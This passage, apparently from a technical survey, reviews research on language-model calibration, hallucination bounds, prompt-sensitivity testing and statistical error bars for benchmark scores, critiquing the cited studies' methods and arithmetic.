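Wrong answers often have a low generation frequency, but treating that frequency as a credence assumes that the two are equal at the temperature used. Matta and colleagues call this assumption "sampling faithfulness". It can hold at only one temperature, unless the distribution is the same at every temperature.

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain why one should not expect the two to coincide in general. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model might have any of three tasks:

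- Completing the sentence "The coin landed on" calls for the frequency with which people write "heads" there. This might be 70%, if writers mention heads more often than heads occur.
- Predicting the next toss calls for "heads" every time. This is right 60% of the time, while choosing "heads" in a random 60% of predictions would be right only 52% of the time.
- Reporting the probability of heads calls for the answer "60%", also every time.

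A good predictor therefore has a generation frequency of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. Many papers would call it overconfident, which Wagner and Abend consider a category error because the frequency was not meant to equal the accuracy. They apply the same reasoning to a model that outputs a person's date of birth with a caveat that the date is uncertain. The caveat may be right even if the date is the same in every sample, because a model built for accuracy should repeat the most probable answer even when that answer is doubtful. Earlier researchers considered the caveat unnecessary in this case.

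This argument explains the mismatch, but someone who reads the frequency of 100% as the probability of heads is still wrong by 40 percentage points. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to report probabilities explicitly. They acknowledge that current models may do this badly, but attribute that to the models rather than the method.

Completing a text does require a credence in one important case. Suppose that texts answering a certain kind of question always give the correct answer, but a model cannot determine which of two cities is correct. Training rewards the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gives the actual text. Its best strategy is to give each city the probability that it is correct, so sampling frequency and credence coincide. They need not coincide when texts are wrong or selective. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that language models tend to describe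 bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

### Calibration over meanings

Base models, which are language models that have only learned to predict text, are well calibrated for the next token. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tested 45 versions of models from four families and found that recalibration reduced the prediction loss by less than 0.34%. Calibration for tokens does not automatically extend to answers that are many tokens long and can be worded in many ways.

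In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer matches how often such answers are correct. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was correct. They ran over 650 evaluations, varying the model, its training, the style of answer and the set of questions, which covered trivia and mathematics. Nearly all base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, which answered far fewer questions correctly.

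Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on how a miscalibrated model can be improved. If the largest class has a share of 70% on certain questions but is correct on only 60% of them, lowering the probability of every text in that class would reduce the prediction loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment, based on the share of the largest class, can reduce the loss. They conjecture that training finds these adjustments whenever they are easy to learn. They are easy to learn only if the network can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed over meanings.

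That condition often fails when a model reasons step by step, because the final answer depends on reasoning it has not yet produced. Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions were underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always correct, although its share of the samples was well below 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation directly by training small additions to several models to predict the distribution of each model's own answers. Models whose answer distributions were easier to predict had lower calibration errors, as expected.

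### What further training changes

Companies train base models further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people prefer. This training often rewards good answers, which gives no reason to expect the frequencies of a model's answers to match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of a 7-billion-parameter model was fairly well calibrated, as was a version trained to imitate example answers. A version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much less well calibrated.

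Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models with their base versions on multiple-choice questions with four options. They also compared several kinds of confidence. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, averaged over the six models:

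| Confidence measure | Base models | Tuned models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The tuned models answered more questions correctly (73% against 68%) but were worse calibrated by every measure. The last three rows come from asking about each option separately. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that gave every option 100% would have an error of 0.75. One tuned model's stated percentages had an error of 0.71, so it must have given high percentages to options that cannot all be correct.

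Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models gave the same answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for the verbal scale. They recommend presenting the answer as the user's, which reduced the calibration error. However, three-quarters of the options in this test were wrong, so any change that generally lowered confidence would have reduced the error in much the same way. The result does not show that the lower scores are better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

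Tuning sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of models on classifying users' requests. Calibration got worse in five pairs and better in three, and in one of those three the error fell from 0.22 to 0.09. Matta and colleagues found that further training a 70-billion-parameter model on human preferences reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.33, but also lowered its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Calibration therefore has to be measured for each product on the questions it will face.

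### Testing whether confidence is coherent

A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Matta and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model for coherence, sampling 16 answers to each question at temperature 0.5. They compared generation frequency, P(True) and stated probability.

One test used questions with two steps, such as "Which river flows through the capital of Australia?" The easier version supplies the answer to the first step: "Which river flows through Canberra?" Confidence in the answer to the full question should not be higher than confidence in the answer to the easier one, because the full question requires an additional fact. Measured by generation frequency, confidence was higher for the full question in 31% of cases. In another test, the generation frequencies for two wordings of the same question differed by 0.163 on average.

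The other scores were almost always close to 100%, and a score that never changes cannot break either rule. Their lower violation rates (as low as 4.9%) and smaller differences between wordings (as low as 0.025) are therefore weak evidence that they are more consistent. The problem showed up in a test of whether confidences in competing answers add up to 1, where stated probabilities added up to about 6, as if the model were certain of six incompatible answers. Generation frequencies pass this test automatically because they are shares of the same samples.

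The 31% is probably too high as an estimate of incoherence, partly because of sampling noise. If the model gave its main answer with probability 0.9 to both versions of a question, two batches of 16 samples would show a violation 38% of the time. Noise also contributes to the difference between wordings. Two batches of 16 from the same distribution, with a true frequency of 0.7, differ by about 0.13 on average. But noise cannot explain all of the difference between wordings. In smaller tests of nine other models, the average spread across several wordings was as high as 0.68, and in a test of six models the spread grew with more samples.

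The other reason is that a coherent believer can violate the rule. Suppose someone is 95% sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia and knows which river flows through Sydney. If the full question is which river flows through Australia's capital, they will be about 95% confident in their answer. If the easier question is which river flows through Canberra, they may have no idea. Their beliefs are mistaken but do not contradict one another. Matta and colleagues argue that the answer to the easier question follows from the answer to the full one by the construction of the dataset, but this holds only if Canberra is the capital, which this person thinks is unlikely. Some of the violations may therefore reflect confident mistakes about the first step.

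### Evidence in the prompt and known posteriors

A prompt can also supply evidence, such as a list of earlier coin tosses. A Bayesian believer who regards the order of the tosses as irrelevant must then satisfy a condition known as the martingale property. The current probability of heads must equal the average of the probabilities that the believer would hold after one more toss:

$$P(X_{n+1} = 1 \mid X_1, \dots, X_n) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(X_{n+2} = 1 \mid X_1, \dots, X_{n+1}) \,\big|\, X_1, \dots, X_n\big].$$

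Suppose someone starts out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, then sees 7 heads in 10 tosses. The probability of another head is then 8/12. Imagining one more toss does not change this forecast, because the probability would become 9/13 after a head and 8/13 after a tail, and the average of these, weighted by 8/12 and 4/12, is again 8/12.

To test a language model, one can have it generate the next toss, add that toss to the prompt, and repeat. The average forecast should not drift, because the model's own random output adds no new information. Falck, Wang and Holmes ran this test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) and found violations of this rule in three experiments. They also found that uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. These results count against reading the models' forecasts as exact Bayesian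 posteriors, though a forecast can break the rule slightly and still be accurate.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, compared models' probabilities with the correct posterior. The simulated problems had three possible states, and the evidence came from a known probability law, so Bayes' rule gave the exact posterior. Dixon presented the evidence to two small OpenAI models and recorded the probabilities they assigned to phrases that stood for the three states. The entropy of these raw probabilities had a correlation of about zero with the entropy of the true posterior, so the models' uncertainty about which phrase to use did not indicate how uncertain the state was given the evidence.

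Dixon then used 240 scenarios with known posteriors to fit a correction for each model. After the correction, the correlation between the entropies was 0.74. On 100 new scenarios, regions built to contain the true posterior 90% of the time did so 94% of the time for one model and 90% for the other. Variation between repeated measurements of a scenario accounted for less than 2% of the remaining squared error, so more calls would hardly have reduced it. The raw probabilities evidently contained useful information, but interpreting them required a correction learned from cases with a known answer.

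A further test used short descriptions of financial markets, each with a manually checked label such as "risk-on". The label indicated by the probabilities of phrases was right in 88.5% of cases, compared with 81.5% for the probabilities that the models wrote out. This counts against asking current models for a number, as Wagner and Abend recommend, although the test measured agreement with a human reading of the text, not with what happened later.

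The corrected estimates were stable under most paraphrases, with 94% staying within a preset margin for one model and 100% for the other. Placing the evidence before the definitions of the states reduced these shares to 71% and 81%, even though the reordering adds no information. A correction fitted with one prompt layout may therefore need refitting for another.

### The same score in two populations

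A constant score equal to a model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but only on the population of questions that supplied that accuracy. Suppose half of the questions are easy and a model gets 90% of them right, while it gets 30% of the hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is 60%. The table compares a constant score of 0.6 with a score of 0.9 for easy questions and 0.3 for hard ones:

| | Constant score | Score that depends on difficulty |
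|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, half of questions hard | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC, half of questions hard | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Average squared error, half of questions hard | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, 80% of questions hard | 0.18 | 0 |

On the original questions, the two scores have the same calibration error but different Brier scores (the average squared difference between the score and the outcome). When the share of hard questions rises to 80%, accuracy falls to 42% and the constant score is 18 points too high. The other score stays calibrated because accuracy within each group has not changed. If users began to ask harder questions within a group, it would become miscalibrated too.

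Matta and colleagues take the point further by considering only the questions that a model gets wrong, where any positive confidence is miscalibrated. This is true but less informative than dividing questions by topic or difficulty, because nobody can select the wrong answers without already knowing which answers are correct.

### Why calibrated text prediction produces false statements

Calibration can require a model to generate falsehoods, as Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nothing else in the training data would help to predict.

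Suppose every training text states one person's birthday, and 20% of the texts state a birthday that appears nowhere else. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of new texts from the same source will state a birthday that is missing from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen birthdays a total probability of about 20%. It has no way to tell which date is correct for a given person, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements. In general, with high probability,

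$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen exactly once} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}.$$

The small terms shrink as the training data grow and as false but plausible statements come to outnumber true ones.

Calibration here concerns how often texts occur. A model is calibrated if all the texts to which it gives a certain probability have the same total probability under the model as in real language. A model that only repeated its training texts would avoid stating false birthdays, but it would be miscalibrated because it would give zero probability to the 20% of new texts that contain unseen facts.

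The theorem does not imply that such a model has bad credences. When asked for a stranger's birthday, it might generate each of the 365 dates with a frequency of 1/365, which is the probability that the date is correct. The falsehood arises because the model samples one date and states it as a fact. Semantic entropy would be high here, and a model could decline to answer on that basis. The theorem also does not cover facts that appear many times in the training data or that follow from a rule, such as sums.

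In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors extended the result to include prompts and models that can answer "I don't know". They also related generating valid answers to recognizing them. If one uses the model's own probabilities to classify an equal mix of valid and invalid answers, the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its misclassification rate, minus correction terms that include a measure of miscalibration.

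The paper attributes the persistence of such errors partly to grading. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing never lowers the expected score. It proposes telling the model a threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is three points at a threshold of 75%. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has a positive expected score only if $p > t$. Under this rule, a model needs a usable estimate of the probability that its best guess is right.

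### Does a useful score have to be a belief?

Many researchers use these scores without claiming that they are beliefs. Hamidieh and colleagues judge their score by how well it ranks answers and by how much accuracy improves when a model declines uncertain questions. Doubling or squaring the score would change neither result. Prediction sets also keep their guaranteed coverage with any score, even an incoherent one.

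The results of Matta and colleagues suggest that a score can help to decide which answers to check even if it breaks the rules of probability. Generation frequency often failed their tests of coherence, yet its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.83, compared with 0.56 and 0.60 for the other two scores. It therefore seems too strong to object, as they do, that such a score has no consistent interpretation and so nobody can rely on it for decisions such as when to abstain. An operator who wants to limit errors to 5% can find a suitable threshold from a sample of questions with known answers, so long as later questions resemble that sample.

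The frequency is much less suitable as a literal probability. Its calibration error on the same questions was 0.25, so an answer with a frequency of 90% could easily have a much lower chance of being correct. This matters when a decision depends on the size of the probability. If acting on a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as acting on a right answer does good, acting is worthwhile only when the probability of being correct is above 90%, and a good ranking does not show which answers meet that threshold.

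Coherence matters when someone combines several confidences. A system working through a ten-step task might estimate its chance of finishing correctly by multiplying the confidence of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. For questions with just two steps, Matta and colleagues found that the generation frequency for the whole question differed from the product of the frequencies for its parts by 0.26 on average. An operator could instead calibrate one score for the whole task against a record of finished tasks, but would need a new record for each kind of task.

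## Controlled experiments: changing the prompt

Rewording a question can change both a model's answer and its confidence in that answer. The simplest experiment compares two prompts while keeping the model and decoding settings fixed. Since answers to the same prompt also vary, the analyst has to compare the two output distributions.

### Testing one pair of prompts

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test that they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. It has four steps:

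1. Draw $k$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to the original prompt and $k$ answers $y'_1, \dots, y'_k$ to the changed one.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers from another network that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Let $s$ be the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Collect the similarities among the original answers, $P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i < j\}$, and those between the two prompts, $P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j)\}$.
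3. Measure the discrepancy $\omega$ between the two collections. The main experiments use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of $P_0$ and $P_1$ from their even mixture.
4. Run a permutation test with $B$ shuffles of the $2k$ answers. If $c$ shuffles give a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is $(1+c)/(1+B)$.

The test shuffles answers rather than similarities because each answer contributes to many similarities, which makes them dependent.

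If the calls were independent, a small p-value is evidence that the two prompts have different output distributions. It does not show which prompt produces better answers. A large p-value may only mean that the sample is too small, or that the embedding places very different answers, such as doses of 5 mg and 50 mg, close together.

The statistic $\omega$ can also miss a change in the answers, because it leaves out similarities among the answers to the changed prompt. Suppose the original prompt yields "Edinburgh" half of the time and "Glasgow" the other half, always in the same words, and the changed prompt always yields "Edinburgh". About half of the pairs in both $P_0$ and $P_1$ then match, so $\omega$ stays near zero however many answers the analyst draws. If the prompts swap roles, every pair in $P_0$ matches but only about half of those in $P_1$ do, and the test easily detects the change.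 Maximum mean discrepancy includes similarities among the answers to the changed prompt and would detect the change in either direction.

In their first case study, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly, but other roles, such as a comedian or a child, changed them significantly in five of eight tests. For seven smaller models, the answers changed significantly in 7 of 28 tests with medical roles and 6 of 28 with the other roles. The researchers conclude that smaller models are less robust, but Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, behaved much like the large ones. Even if no role had an effect, three or four of the 72 tests would on average be significant at the 5% level by chance.

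The values of $\omega$ are hard to interpret by themselves. For GPT-4, $\omega$ was 0.22 for the doctor role, which was not significant, and 0.32 for the comedian role ($p < 0.001$). Sampling alone can evidently produce a value around 0.2, so the distance from zero exaggerates the effect, as it does with FID.

The choice of embedding can also reverse the result. With OpenAI's Ada embedding, which most of the experiments used, the medical roles had nonsignificant values of 0.17 to 0.21. With three other embeddings, all four medical roles were significant, although $\omega$ was only 0.02 to 0.09. Replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with an energy distance gave the doctor role a value of 0.01 and a p-value below 0.001. The finding that medical roles leave the answers unchanged therefore depends on the choice of embedding and distance.

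In another case study, models gave advice on heart disease for invented patients. Changing a patient's name should not affect the advice, but changing the cholesterol level should. Phi-3 responded to the largest share of relevant edits when the permitted rate of significant changes after irrelevant edits was 1%, and Mistral-7B did when it was 5%. In a third study, which compared models on a fixed prompt, only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly from GPT-4. The other models are very unlikely to have had exactly GPT-4's output distribution, so the lack of a significant difference for them mostly reflects the number of samples.

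### When a tiny p-value means little

Two wordings of a question are also very unlikely to produce exactly the same output distribution. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) examined models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama3.2-3B, the internal representations of equivalent prompts started almost identical and moved further apart from layer to layer, which allows their next-token probabilities to differ. Making the representations identical at one layer reduced the model's sensitivity to wording.

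With enough samples, an analyst can detect the effect of almost any rewording. Suppose "Edinburgh" makes up 90% of the answers to one wording and 91% of the answers to another. The p-value for the same one-percentage-point difference is about 0.8 with 100 calls to each wording, about 0.02 with 10,000, and below one in a trillion with 100,000.

One remedy is to compare the edit with rewordings that should not matter. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) uses a composite null hypothesis of changes that the user considers irrelevant. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing an edit with paraphrases that change a similar share of the tokens, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. It adds that the effect should probably also exceed the variation between repeated samples from the unchanged prompt.

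A study can also pool many pairs of prompts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had a model rewrite 285 moral dilemmas and kept the 262 rewrites that two judges accepted. Four models showed no reliable shift in how often they protected the living subject first. Other rewordings could still have an effect, as the paper notes. Changes in individual answers could also cancel out in the average.

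### Accuracy over a hundred templates

Most benchmarks put every question into one template, with fixed instructions and formatting. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead study how accuracy varies across a pool of templates. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $j$ correctly with template $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $S_i$ be the average of $Y_{ij}$ over all questions. The estimand is the distribution of $S_1, \dots, S_I$, including its quantiles. They interpret the 5% quantile as performance for a user unfamiliar with prompting, the median as typical performance, and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve. These interpretations hold only if the pool resembles the prompts such people write.

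Testing every template on every question would be expensive. The method, PromptEval, tests a small sample of combinations, chosen so that each template and each question appears about equally often. It then fits the model

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ describes how well template $i$ works and $\beta_j$ how hard question $j$ is. Psychologists know this as the Rasch model, which they use to compare people who have taken different test questions. The fitted model fills in the missing results, and the analyst computes each $S_i$ and the quantiles from observed and predicted results together. More elaborate versions predict $\theta_i$ from the text of the template.

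On MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, PromptEval accurately estimated quantiles over 100 templates with the computation of two ordinary runs. The extreme quantiles needed more data than the median. For most of the 15 open models, the best and worst templates within a subject differed by about 10 percentage points on average. When scores were averaged over subjects, the differences were much smaller, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. The gap between the best and worst templates grows with the number of templates. In 100 draws from a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest values averages about five standard deviations, so a gap of 10 points is consistent with a standard deviation of only 2.

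The Rasch model assumes that a good template helps with every question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that this is often false. In tests of four models, the interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability in individual results, and a single template was rarely the best or worst throughout. PromptEval can still estimate average accuracy well when these interactions cancel out, but its prediction for a single combination is less reliable.

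### A success rate for every question

Newer studies therefore look at individual questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and gave them to 13 models. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. Some of these differences don't affect accuracy. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 had a mismatch rate of 21.8%, but it was right on only 9.1% of questions in their original wording and 6.8% by majority vote across wordings, so at least 5.9 points of the mismatch must be changes between a wrong answer and no attempt.

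In October 2026, the same group made each question's success rate the basic quantity. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, define the accessibility $A_q$ of a question $q$ as the probability that the model succeeds on a randomly chosen wording of it. The accessibility profile is the distribution of $A_q$ over a benchmark's questions. For $k$ independently drawn wordings, it gives two further quantities:

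$$\text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\left[1 - (1 - A_q)^k\right], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\left[A_q^k\right].$$

Access@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ wordings succeeds, and Reliable@$k$ is the probability that all of them do. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions under every wording and the rest under none, while a second answers every question under 60% of its wordings. Both have a mean accessibility of 0.6. With five wordings, the first scores 0.60 on both measures, while the second has an Access@5 of 0.99 and a Reliable@5 of 0.08.

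The experiments covered six benchmarks, with 18 to 21 models on each. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and other models checked that they asked the same thing. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 97% to 98% of pairs. Each question had at least five wordings, and the models used greedy decoding. The table gives medians over the models:

| Benchmark | Right on the original wording | Right on every wording | Right on at least one |
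|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

Faghih and colleagues also compared 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibilities were within 2 points of each other. In 53% of the pairs, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked different models higher. Much of this disagreement follows from arithmetic. Access@2 and Reliable@2 add up to twice the mean accessibility, so if two models have equal means, the one that leads on one measure trails by the same amount on the other. A stronger result is that in eight pairs, each model led on one of the two @5 measures by a significant margin of more than 2 points. On MMLU, for example,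 Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama-3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

To separate the effect of wording from decoding noise, the researchers gave four models seven wordings of each question and drew five answers to each wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 model-benchmark combinations, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the disagreement rate was 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% within a wording. Spreading five attempts over five wordings, instead of using one wording five times, raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

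Noise also matters when a developer changes a model. On GSM8K, turning on step-by-step reasoning in six sizes of Qwen3 raised the accessibility of 20% of questions and lowered it for 7%. But when the researchers ran the 8B model twice with identical settings, accessibility was lower in the second run for about 5% of questions, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Many of the apparent losses could therefore be noise. The effect was larger on MMLU, where average accuracy fell by 3.0 points and the share of questions answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points.

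### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring artefact?

Sadrieh cites earlier work that found a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent prompt formats. *Brittlebench* tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Paraphrases lowered their average scores by up to 0.38 and 5.66 points respectively, and typos and similar changes to words lowered them by up to 6.49 and 9.32. Each figure is the largest loss within its group of changes, so a typical loss is smaller. Among six open models, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Each test used a single run, so the measured prompt sensitivity includes decoding noise.

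Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, reply that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, without using a full answer. A template that leads the model to phrase its answer differently can lower the score even if the model would have answered correctly. Hua and colleagues compared this method with scoring by a language model, which judged whether the full answer matched the correct one.

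On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005, and the average rank correlation between templates for four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. For mathematics, where the conventional method already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

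*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports this explanation for open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. It found smaller gaps between the English and Spanish versions of the same benchmarks when it scored several paraphrases of each answer option.

The study by Hua and colleagues also contains evidence of sensitivity to the prompt template. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall and 52% of the GPQA questions, and varied for the rest. The reported agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81) implies that two randomly chosen templates disagree on at most about 9% of questions. In the main experiments by Faghih and colleagues, different wordings disagreed in up to 16.4% of cases. The two groups' measurements differ much less than their conclusions,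 partly because one group emphasises averages and the other emphasises individual questions.

The studies also differ in what they changed, since Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and format around a question, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the question itself. Scoring is unlikely to explain all of the sensitivity to rewording, because the same scoring rule applied to the answers from rewording and from repeated sampling. Scoring could still contribute if some wordings led to answers in a format that the rule did not parse correctly.

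The scoring critique therefore holds for the largest swings in average accuracy, but it does not show that individual answers are stable. Whether a formatting failure counts as an artefact also depends on how the model is used. If a company's software accepts only a single letter, a correct answer written as a full sentence is a failure for that company.

None of these studies establishes how sensitive the strongest models of late 2026 are. Hua and colleagues tested models from April 2025 or earlier. Faghih and colleagues included GPT-5.4-Mini, but tested mostly older and smaller models. *Brittlebench* used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its main tests asked both commercial models for only the letter of an answer. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy, but its average loss from the most damaging changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

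### Which number to report

There are several ways to summarise results over wordings, and each answers a different question:

| Summary | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mean over wordings | How often does a randomly worded request succeed? |
| Worst case for each question | How many questions does the model get right however people ask them? |
| Best case for each question | How many questions can the model get right under at least one wording? |
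| One declared prompt | How well does the model perform with exactly this text? |

Accuracy with the worst single template can be higher than accuracy when each question is scored with its own worst template. Suppose a model answers one of two questions correctly only with template A and the other only with template B. Accuracy is 50% with either template, but 0% if each question is scored with its worst template and 100% if each is scored with its best.

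A developer whose system acts on answers without checking them should look at the worst case across wordings. That result depends on how many wordings the test includes. With seven wordings, for example, a question with an accessibility of 0.9 has a 48% chance of passing them all. Reporting Reliable@5 sets the number of wordings at five.

The best case is useful when someone can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program's tests. It is weak evidence of knowledge on multiple-choice questions. A model that guessed at random among four options, independently for each of seven wordings, would be right at least once on 87% of questions, about the same as the median for MMLU in the table of results.

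Testing with one declared prompt takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but a developer who chooses the prompt after seeing the results can inflate the score. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six embedding models with about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks. Most models' published scores were above their own median over these prompts. Giving one model its best prompt for each task, while the others kept their default prompts, moved it from fifth place to third. Embedding models do not generate text, but generative models have the same selection problem. If scores vary over prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 40 will be about 4 points above the mean on average.

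Reporting a mean need not require more queries than a single-prompt test. Faghih and colleagues simulated testing two wordings of half of the questions instead of one wording of all of them. On every benchmark except MATH-500, which had only 106 questions, this method estimated mean accessibility to within 5 points in at least 95% of simulations for every model.

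## Repeated benchmark runs: these questions or questions like them

Suppose a model scores 84% on a benchmark of 500 questions. If someone runs it again on the same questions, the score will change slightly, because the model's answers vary. If someone replaces the questions with 500 similar ones, the score will usually change more, because the new set may be easier or harder. An error bar can describe either kind of repetition. On one coding benchmark, the two error bars differed by a factor of about four.

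Many published scores have no error bar. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The error bars that are reported are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% below the correct value.

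### Two targets and two standard errors

Suppose a benchmark has $m$ questions and a model answers each of them $n$ times. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly. The fixed-benchmark target is the average of $p_i$ over exactly these questions. The population target is the average over the wider population of questions that the benchmark stands for. The share of correct answers among all $mn$ runs estimates both, but with different standard errors:

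$$\text{SE}_{\text{fixed}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{mn}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{population}} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/n}{m}}.$$

Here $W$, the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, is the variance within questions and $B$ is the variance of $p_i$ between questions, as for prompt wordings. Both formulas assume independent runs, and the population formula also assumes independently drawn questions. Estimating $W$ takes at least two runs per question. For the population target, the analyst can estimate the standard error by simply dividing the standard deviation of the $m$ question averages by $\sqrt{m}$.

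*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case. If a model always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half, it scores 50% every time. This score has no sampling error as an estimate of the fixed-benchmark target, but as an estimate of the population target it has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of questions, because another set of questions might contain more or fewer that the model can solve. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for the population target runs from about 40% to 60%, and repeating the test on the same questions does not narrow it.

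Real benchmarks can come close to this case. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Pooling each model's 495 results as if they were independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems (a median factor of 2.05) and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set (1.96).

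For the median model, differences between problems accounted for 74% of the variance of a single run. For a model with this split and 50% accuracy, pooling all runs as if they were independent would give an interval of ±4.4 percentage points. The correct interval is ±2.2 points for accuracy on these 99 problems and ±8.8 points for accuracy on problems like them. With the intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

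Even unlimited runs per problem would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and at most 23% for any model. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend two or three runs per problem, which is enough to estimate $W$, and using the remaining runs on more problems. They used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition might help more at higher temperatures.

### Related questions and paired comparisons

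The standard reference for the population view is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller assumes that the questions are random draws from an unseen "super-population" and that there are enough of them for the average score to be approximately normal. The 95% interval is then the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

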